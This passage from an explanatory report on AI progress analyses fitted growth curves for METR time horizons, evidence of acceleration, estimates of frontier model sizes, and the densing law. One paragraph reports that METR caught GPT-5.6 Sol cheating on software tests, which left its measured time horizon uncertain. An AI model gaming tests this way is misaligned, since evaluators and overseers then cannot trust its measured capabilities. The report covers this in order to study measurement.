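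In this simplified case, however, the growth rate can only fall, whereas growth in METR's series sped up from roughly threefold a year to roughly tenfold. The fitted version can reproduce that acceleration because of the "1 +" in its formula, which means that reasoning adds almost nothing until γ₂ × r becomes comparable to 1, and then speeds up growth for a while. So the theorem shows that a plateau can follow a long, nearly exponential rise, but the simplified product describes the actual series poorly.

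The fit puts the inflection point of base models at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The second date was more than six months after the newest model in the data, and only about seven of the 15 models had reasoning training. Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) in place of the two sigmoids. The squared errors were 204 for sigmoids, 512 for splines and 2,875 for exponentials, though the newest models again dominate this score. The plateau is an assumption, because any model built from two sigmoids must level off. Ge and colleagues say the real question is whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, which can't be determined from these data.

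### The plateau against later models

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The first model in the data after 6 June 2025 was xAI's Grok-4, released in July with a horizon of about 110 minutes, so the simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of a little under four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same month as the paper, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

The comparison needs a correction because METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about six hours. That is still well below the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6, but that estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes,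 mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon could therefore be at the adjusted ceiling, but later models are above it. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week.

The product of sigmoids is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's 137-minute horizon would have grown to nearly seven hours by then. Each component can at most double after its inflection point, and both had passed theirs, so the horizon could at most quadruple from there, to about 27 hours, or 42 after the same correction for the task suite. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September doesn't strictly refute the model, but the fitted version could be right only if nearly all the remaining growth happened within about two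 months.

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander puts Ge and colleagues' paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The others are United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening, and energy forecasts that year after year showed the growth of solar power levelling off. Alexander chose these cases because they failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong. He also describes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, each with its own limit, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for the next technology. This pattern matches Ge and colleagues' product of sigmoids. He objects to their timing, because a process that must level off eventually need not do so when someone analyses it.

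For people who have no model of what drives AI progress, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which gives another seven years, and puts the chance that the trend ends within two years at 22%. The figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

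t/(t + s)

For t = 7 and s = 2, this is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22%. The seven further years are the median. Alexander calls them an average, but the mean of this distribution is infinite.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend is taken to have begun. Counting from GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017, lowers the chance of an end within two years to 18%. But he also says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If the speed-up of 2024 counts as a change, the trend was only about two years old when he wrote, and the chance is 50%. Lindy's law also assumes that the trend is being observed at a random point in its life. That is doubtful, because people start arguing about a trend once it has become striking, which may be late. And the law concerns only how long a trend lasts, so the change it predicts could as easily be a further acceleration as a plateau. Alexander presents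 it as a default for people who know nothing more specific, and anyone who knows how fast data centres can grow should use that knowledge instead.

### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judged each curve by how well it predicted later models, a kind of test that Ge and colleagues could not use. For ECI, for example, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with what followed. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and compared again, and so on until no models were left. This is called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

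They applied the test to ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. The eight candidate curves were:

- a single straight line,
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest,
- a line with at most one bend,
- five curves that keep getting steeper, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a finite date.

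Three of the four measures had accelerated, and the pair of lines predicted them best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The researchers also checked whether removing a single model, or a consecutive tenth of the data, would change which curve predicted best. On any one measure it often did, and several of the steepening curves then predicted best, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

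None of the eight curves has a ceiling, because the study was designed to distinguish steady from accelerating progress and did not test whether progress is levelling off. The best-fitting curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any existed. It implies that the horizon will keep growing exponentially at the new, faster rate. The steepening curves fit the past nearly as well, but they imply that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

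The cause of the change is also uncertain. Around the same time, companies began using much more computation when models answer questions and relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, and the label "reasoning model" covers both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the date of the break by fitting it to the data and got April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. With so few models, a fitted break can easily be off by several months, but the early date is a reason not to attribute the whole change to reasoning training.

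If reinforcement learning did cause the speed-up, it may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that in 2026 or 2027 growth will slow from about tenfold a year, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget many times over while its total spending grows modestly, but not once that budget makes up much of the total. This is a concrete mechanism for a plateau. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when the doubling time of 3.6 months still amounted to tenfold growth a year.

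The measures that accelerated are mostly in mathematics and programming. AI companies have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI warns that progress on such tasks may not have accelerated in the same way.

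WeirdML V2 complicates this explanation, because it is also an automatically scored programming benchmark, yet a single straight line best predicted progress on it. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained them for. Perhaps the speed-up depends on how closely a task resembles the training, and not only on whether a program can check the answer. But the WeirdML series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could have missed a real change of pace.

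METR's report on Anthropic points to a second break, around October 2025. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated the speed-up at 1.3-fold to threefold, and that the evidence included test scores for three internal models better than any the public had seen. Earlier in the year, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken the trend, when it was the only model that seemed to have done so. The result might have been a fluke, or the product of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not repeat at the same rate. Models might also have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI might have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two explanations more likely. METR, which later had several more models and access to the company's records, mainly favoured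 the last.

Anyone watching for another break in the trend needs a fixed baseline. Some companies have promised to act if AI progresses much faster than its past trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that if they keep updating the trend with new data, gradual acceleration will raise the baseline too, and progress could become many times faster without ever getting far ahead of the trend.

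### How few data points separate the curves

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results on individual tasks, which are far more numerous than the models. It uses item response theory and models ability as a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well. The table gives their mean forecasts, with 95% intervals, for when models will complete half of the tasks that take people a month, and half of those that take 125 years. Some forecasters associate the 125-year threshold with fully automated coding.

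| Growth in ability | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

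A METR researcher replied that the accelerating and levelling-off curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2, and guessed that the best fit would be a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The essay's author then added the older models, and the four curves still fit about equally well. A fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date, was uninformative because the estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption.

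Thousands of task results don't help much in determining the shape of the growth curve, because they mainly make the estimate of each model's ability more precise. The shape depends on how ability changes from one model to the next, and there are only a few dozen models.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculate how much data an ideal observer would need to tell steady from accelerating growth. In their setting, improvements arrive at random times and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Either the average wait stays the same, or it shrinks by a fixed proportion with every improvement. The observer sees every improvement without error, and knows both the initial rate and how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. To keep the chance of a wrong verdict at 5% in either case, the observer needs about

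n ≈ 3.19/ℓ^(2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the rate rises each time. An acceleration one-eighth as strong takes four times as many improvements to detect.

Li and colleagues did not fit this to AI data, but it gives a sense of scale. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ℓ is about 0.105, and the observer needs about 14 doublings. METR's horizon doubled between nine and ten times from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. An observer who must also estimate the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many, or 23, though Li and colleagues have not proved that figure. Real doublings may be more regular than in this setting, which would make the task easier, but measurement error would make it harder. No fixed amount of data can rule out a sufficiently slight acceleration.

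The errors are largest for the newest models, which matter most for the shape of the curve. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The curve-fitting method can also give a model a shorter horizon for doing better. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. METR also thinks it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not exclude anything from 0% to 60%. An error that inflated only the latest points would make progress appear to accelerate.

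METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts the model's time horizon at anywhere from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the cheating. METR trusts neither figure. The lower one would suggest a slowdown, and the higher one a leap far above the trend.

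Combining many benchmarks reduces some of this noise, but false alarms remain a risk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detection method on simulated data. The method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. If a forecaster initially puts the chance that the pace has doubled at 20%, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real acceleration.

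Besides predicting a plateau too early, forecasters have also extrapolated accelerating growth too far. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recall, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this is the likelier outcome if AI speeds up AI research, because each round of improvement takes time, and reaching infinity by a particular date would require that time to shrink towards zero. Near the border between the two kinds of growth, measurements would hardly help to tell them apart.

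Small differences in the shape of the curve can greatly change long-range forecasts. One widely used model, from the AI Futures Project, has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR (2026) warns that there is little data on this parameter. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that at the default of 0.92, where each doubling is 8% easier than the one before, the model forecasts superintelligence in July 2034. At 1, which is plain exponential growth, the forecast moves to after 2045.

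## The size of frontier models

The number of parameters in frontier models grew about 15,000-fold from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, then fell by perhaps a factor of ten, and has since risen again. None of the curves in the previous section fits this pattern. Capability kept improving throughout. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their best models, so much of this history comes from estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

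### The rise to GPT-4 and the reversal

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. If growth had continued at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that the leading models of that time had far fewer, about 200 billion for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

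Some of his evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. The best of these in December 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4, which was reportedly 25 times the size of Llama 3.3.

### Speed and price as clues to size

Erdil estimated the size of closed models from how fast companies serve them and how much they charge. To generate a token, chips must read the model's active parameters from memory and compute with them. A smaller model can therefore answer each user faster, or let one chip serve more users, which lowers the cost per token. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at up to 55 tokens per second and cost $30 per million, and the original GPT-4 cost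 $60.

Estimating a model's size from these figures requires assumptions about hardware and profit. Erdil assumed that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour. At $10 per million tokens, a chip must generate 83 tokens per second across all its users to cover that cost. If OpenAI charges twice its hardware costs, the chip must be generating 167 tokens per second. Erdil simulated the speed and cost of running GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on these chips. With a plausible markup, the version that matched GPT-4o's speed and price was about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that the resulting estimate of 200 billion parameters could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

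Erdil's estimate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size relies more on judgement. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and a very well optimised system might have run even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. Erdil estimated that Sonnet was much smaller than GPT-4 because he assumed Anthropic charges well above its costs, and because the model hardly slowed down when given 100,000 tokens of text.

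A model's price and speed depend only loosely on its size. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later released two models with 2.8 trillion parameters each, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, both in 2026. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3, and Moonshot also sells a version with the same capability that runs two to three times as fast. K3.1 Pro costs $10 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-4o in 2024, although it has 14 times as many parameters as Erdil estimated for GPT-4o. Chips and software improved in between, and K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with only 104 billion active parameters. Running costs depend mostly on active parameters, so a low price is weak evidence about the total parameter count.

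### Disclosed sizes up to November 2026

Open-weight models provide a firmer record. The table starts with Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest leading models when Erdil wrote.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| Llama 3.3 | Meta | December 2024 | 70 billion | 70 billion |
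| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | — |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | — |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | about 1 trillion | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described K3 as the largest open-weight model to date and reported that Alibaba planned to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The figures for Meta's newest model come from Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), and the size of Mistral's comes from Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

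The total parameter count of the largest open-weight model rose sevenfold in two years and passed GPT-4's reported size. The number of parameters active for each token fell. K3.1 Pro uses about a quarter as many per token as Llama 3.1 405B, and fewer than GPT-3 did in 2020. These models need much more memory than their predecessors but less computation per token.

The growth rate of frontier parameter counts depends heavily on the starting point. Omdia's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) puts it at about 5% a year since 2021, after a more than hundredfold increase in the two years before. Parameter counts grew 16-fold in the six years from GPT-3 to Kimi K3, or more than 50% a year, but about 14% a year from GPT-4 to Kimi K3.

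Elon Musk has given sizes for some of xAI's closed models, which shrank and then grew again. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* quotes a plan for Grok 5 to have 6 trillion parameters, twice the 3 trillion of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that by June 2026 xAI had finished training a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as its production model, which implies that the production model had around 500 billion. The new base became Grok 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026) calls it the company's smartest model yet, although it has half as many parameters as Grok 4. Grok 5 was still unreleased on 10 November 2026, when Musk predicted that it would surpass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months (IBTimes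 UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026)).

### Estimating size from factual knowledge

A model's factual recall can be used to estimate its size without relying on its price. A model can't derive the year an obscure museum opened, as it could the answer to an algebra problem, so it has to store the year in its parameters. Picking one year out of 500 plausible ones takes about nine bits, and experiments suggest that models can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that can recall many obscure facts must therefore have many parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this method to estimate the sizes of closed models.

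Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. An automated check removed 89 of them, mostly because several people or places shared a name. Li then put the questions to 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = α log₁₀ N + β

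Here N is the total number of parameters and α is 0.159, so a model with ten times as many parameters has an accuracy about 16 percentage points higher. Solving for N gives an estimate of a model's size from its accuracy. The fit has an R² of 0.910. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval was a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

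The high R² partly reflects the range of sizes, because almost any test of knowledge can distinguish a model with 135 million parameters from one with a trillion. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, the type most relevant to the frontier, R² is 0.67. It falls to 0.41 when active parameters are used instead of total parameters, which suggests that these models store facts across all their experts. Because the scale is logarithmic, an accuracy that is off by eight percentage points changes the estimated size by a factor of three. Training choices can cause such errors. The method put Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model at 490 billion.

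The scoring rules can matter even more. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found that the code did not follow the paper's stated method. Wrong answers carried a penalty, but the code replaced any negative score for a tier with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more often, and it flattened the fitted line, which inflated the size estimates for highly accurate models. They also flagged 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they also considered unreliable. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably size closed models, and listed reasonable scoring choices that gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion for GPT-5.5.

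The current version has no penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges:

| Model | 90% range, total parameters |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

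The true uncertainty is wider for the largest models, where Li had calibration models of only two sizes, 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Adding open-weight models as large as Kimi K3 to the calibration set could help. The estimates are lower bounds for models that often refuse to answer, because a refusal counts the same as not knowing. Without extended reasoning, the estimate for Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not a smaller model.

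Musk's figure of 3 trillion for Grok 4 falls inside Li's range, but this is weak evidence for Li's method because the range is tenfold. Comparing Li's estimates with Erdil's is more informative. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of the questions and GPT-4o 65.4%, which on Li's line correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. The ranges around these figures include both the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4 and the 200 billion Erdil estimated for GPT-4o. But Li's line makes GPT-4o more than half the size of GPT-4, while Erdil put it at an eighth. If the errors in Li's two estimates are independent, the range around their ratio just about includes an eighth, so the two methods barely agree on how much OpenAI's models shrank.

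### Erdil's forecast

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and he expected that generation in the first half of 2025. According to Musk, Grok 3, released in February 2025, had well over GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters. The other models' sizes are only estimates, and Li's ranges for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all include 1.8 trillion.

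Comparing the models' scores directly avoids some of this uncertainty, because an error that shifts every estimate by the same factor cancels out. All four newer models scored higher than GPT-4 on Li's questions, at 70.7% to 79.5%. On Li's line, those scores correspond to 1.4 to nearly 5 times GPT-4's parameters. The forecast was therefore probably right about total parameters, but it may have been wrong about active parameters, which this method cannot measure.

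Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that generation, a period that runs into 2028. This looks likely so far, since ten times Grok 3 would be 30 trillion parameters, and the highest of Li's ranges, for GPT-5.5 Pro, ends at 17 trillion. Erdil calculated that 2024 hardware could already serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, at about $3,000 per million output tokens. He thought this was close to the cost of hiring a person, and that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasons for longer.

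### Why models shrank after GPT-4

Until 2023, developers mostly aimed for compute-optimal training. Then demand for ChatGPT and GPT-4 made serving users a large part of the total cost, so overtraining began to save money.

The corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues shows what this costs. Chinchilla's parameter penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty 0.0752. Halving the model's 70 billion parameters multiplies the first penalty by 2^0.3478, or 1.27, which raises it to 0.1037. For the same loss, the data penalty must fall by the same amount, to 0.0530. The number of tokens must then rise by a factor of

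(0.0752/0.0530)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.6

Training a model with half the parameters on 2.6 times the tokens takes 30% more compute. Once trained, a model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, so the smaller model saves 70 billion operations per token and offsets its extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach that total in 25 days.

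| Parameters | Training tokens for the same loss | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Tokens served to break even with 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | — |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | about 1,700 | 5.2 | 24 trillion |
| under 11 billion | no amount is enough | — | — | — |

The compute needed for overtraining rises quickly as the model shrinks. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size needs 21 times the tokens to match its loss, and below about 11 billion parameters no number of tokens is enough, because the parameter penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties combined. With the original constants instead of the corrected ones, the 35-billion-parameter model would need about 8% less training compute than Chinchilla, because that fit implied an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter.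 *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that the optimal ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under three different ways of counting the parameters of the models behind the fit.

Developers have gone well beyond that ratio. Erdil gives the example of Meta, which used much more training compute for Llama 3 than for Llama 2 but kept a version at 70 billion parameters. Epoch AI's training compute figure for the Llama 3 model of that size, about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, implies 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter.

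Switching from Kaplan's scaling rule to Hoffmann's also let developers train smaller models, even if they cared only about training costs. If training compute rises 100-fold, Kaplan's rule calls for 29 times as many parameters and Hoffmann's for only 10 times as many. This was a one-time change, so it gives no reason to expect models to shrink further.

Reasoning at run time made speed more valuable. A model that only has to keep up with a human reader can be fairly slow. But if it writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, a model that generates 100 tokens per second shows the user only about nine per second.

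Synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models, gives developers another way to use more compute without making the model larger. Erdil compares it to AlphaGo, which learned Go from games it played against itself. Developers can use a lot of compute to produce each training token and still keep the ratio of tokens to parameters near the optimum. He also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, points to tools instead, because a model that can run a program on an ordinary processor needs to do less of the work itself.

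Other factors favour larger models. Serving a large model gets cheaper as chips improve. Erdil also expected small models to lose track of information in long contexts or miss the complex patterns needed to solve hard problems. Mixture-of-experts designs let a developer add total parameters without a proportional increase in computation per token, which helps explain how Kimi K3.1 Pro can be larger than GPT-4 and still cost a sixth as much per output token.

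### When size, compute and capability diverge

OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model for chat, and charged $150 per million output tokens. GPT-5 followed six months later at $10, and was clearly more capable. Prices are a loose guide to size, but a 15-fold gap probably means that GPT-5 has far fewer active parameters. If it has a fifth as many, OpenAI would have needed five times as many training tokens to match GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, so GPT-5 probably used less pretraining compute too. OpenAI has not published parameter counts, training tokens or compute for either model, and Li's range for GPT-5 is too wide to settle its total size. The most likely source of the improvement is reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 did not have.

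Epoch AI's estimates of training compute illustrate the same problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times its estimate for GPT-4, but it inferred this figure by comparing GPT-4.5's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate would be too low if GPT-4.5 got unusually little capability from its compute. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models because they also use compute when answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

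Size and training compute can also diverge in cases where both are known fairly well. Epoch AI estimates from xAI's hardware and training time that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 22 times as much as GPT-4. But by Musk's figure, Grok 3 has only 1.7 times as many parameters.

Moonshot AI improved Kimi K3 without making it larger. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the upgrade, K3.1 Pro, used far more compute in post-training than K3 did. The score on the company's internal test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%.

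A more capable model can still store less knowledge. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point above Claude Fable 5, but its factual recall was worse, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. By Li's reasoning, Fable 5 could well be the larger model despite its lower score.

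## The size needed for a fixed level of capability

The model size needed to reach a given score can keep falling while the largest models grow. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed that threshold with 3.8 billion, 142 times fewer. This amounts to a 12-fold fall each year, or a halving every 3.4 months.

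Starting from PaLM exaggerates the fall. Chinchilla passed the same threshold in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, and from there the size needed fell 18-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year. PaLM was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, so part of the 142-fold drop came from a one-time correction of that imbalance, prompted by Hoffmann and colleagues. We also can't tell from two models and one threshold whether the fall was exponential.

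### Capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure that can use every model, whatever its score. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂/N

A model's effective size, N̂, is the number of parameters a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. Its density is N̂ divided by N, its actual number of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters that gets the same score as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

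To find N̂, Xiao and colleagues need a curve that gives the reference family's score at any size. They trained six small models, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, but most of these do no better than random guessing on the benchmarks, so a curve fitted directly to their scores would be useless. Their loss on the correct answers still improves steadily with size. Xiao and colleagues therefore fitted the loss first:

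L = aN^−α + bD^−β

They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score, using larger models that do better than chance. To get a model's effective size, they worked backwards, converting its score to a loss and then the loss to a number of parameters. The second conversion also requires a number of training tokens, which they set at one trillion.

They applied this to 29 open-weight models released since Meta's first Llama in February 2023, on five benchmarks of academic knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from Xiao and colleagues' own group, had reached about 3. A straight line through the logarithm of the highest density to date, which they call the densing law, rises by 0.0073 a day:

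ln ρ_max = At + B, with A ≈ 0.0073

The doubling time is ln 2/A, or 95 days. Elsewhere the paper rounds A to 0.007 and gives 3.3 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Over a year, density would rise 11-fold with a doubling time of 3.5 months, 12-fold with 3.3 months, and 14-fold with 95 days.

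If the law holds, a developer can match today's best open model in three and a half months with half the parameters. Xiao and colleagues give the example of MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which roughly matched Mistral-7B four months later with 35% of the parameters. At that rate, the required size halves every 84 days. This comparison doesn't depend on the reference family, because two models with the same score have the same effective size. The ratio of their densities therefore depends only on their actual sizes.

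### What could inflate the trend

The reference family matters when the densest models of different dates have different scores, because the curve then converts a gain in score into a number of parameters. The result depends heavily on α. Lowering the part of the loss due to size by 10% takes 35% more parameters if α is 0.35, but 52% more if α is 0.25. Xiao and colleagues estimated α from models with at most 0.8 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, then extended the curve to more than ten times as many parameters and 20 times as many tokens. On larger models, they checked only the step from loss to score, which accurately predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions of parameters.

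MiniCPM-3-4B came out about three times as dense as the reference models, although all of them learned from the same collection of text. Its advantage must come from more training, other differences in method, or error in extending the curve.

More training is a large part of the general trend. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to more and better data, noting that Llama 1 learned from 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 from 15 trillion. Better data is an efficiency gain, but more data of the same quality is only overtraining. The effect of overtraining can be roughly estimated with the corrected scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 9.5-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion, so its density is 1.2. With 15 trillion tokens, it matches a 23-billion-parameter model trained on one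 trillion, and its density is 2.9. Density more than doubles with no change of method, but training uses 11 times the compute. The density of the densest models rose about 30-fold over the period, or five doublings, so on this estimate extra tokens would explain roughly a quarter of the rise. Xiao and colleagues' constants are for a different kind of loss, so the true share could be quite different.

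*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* raises the same objection, that the trend might simply come from developers using ever more compute to train small models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this by estimating the highest scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones on four of six tasks, while the limit in mathematics kept rising. So on those four tasks, when a smaller model matches an older one, compute has probably made up for much of the difference in size.

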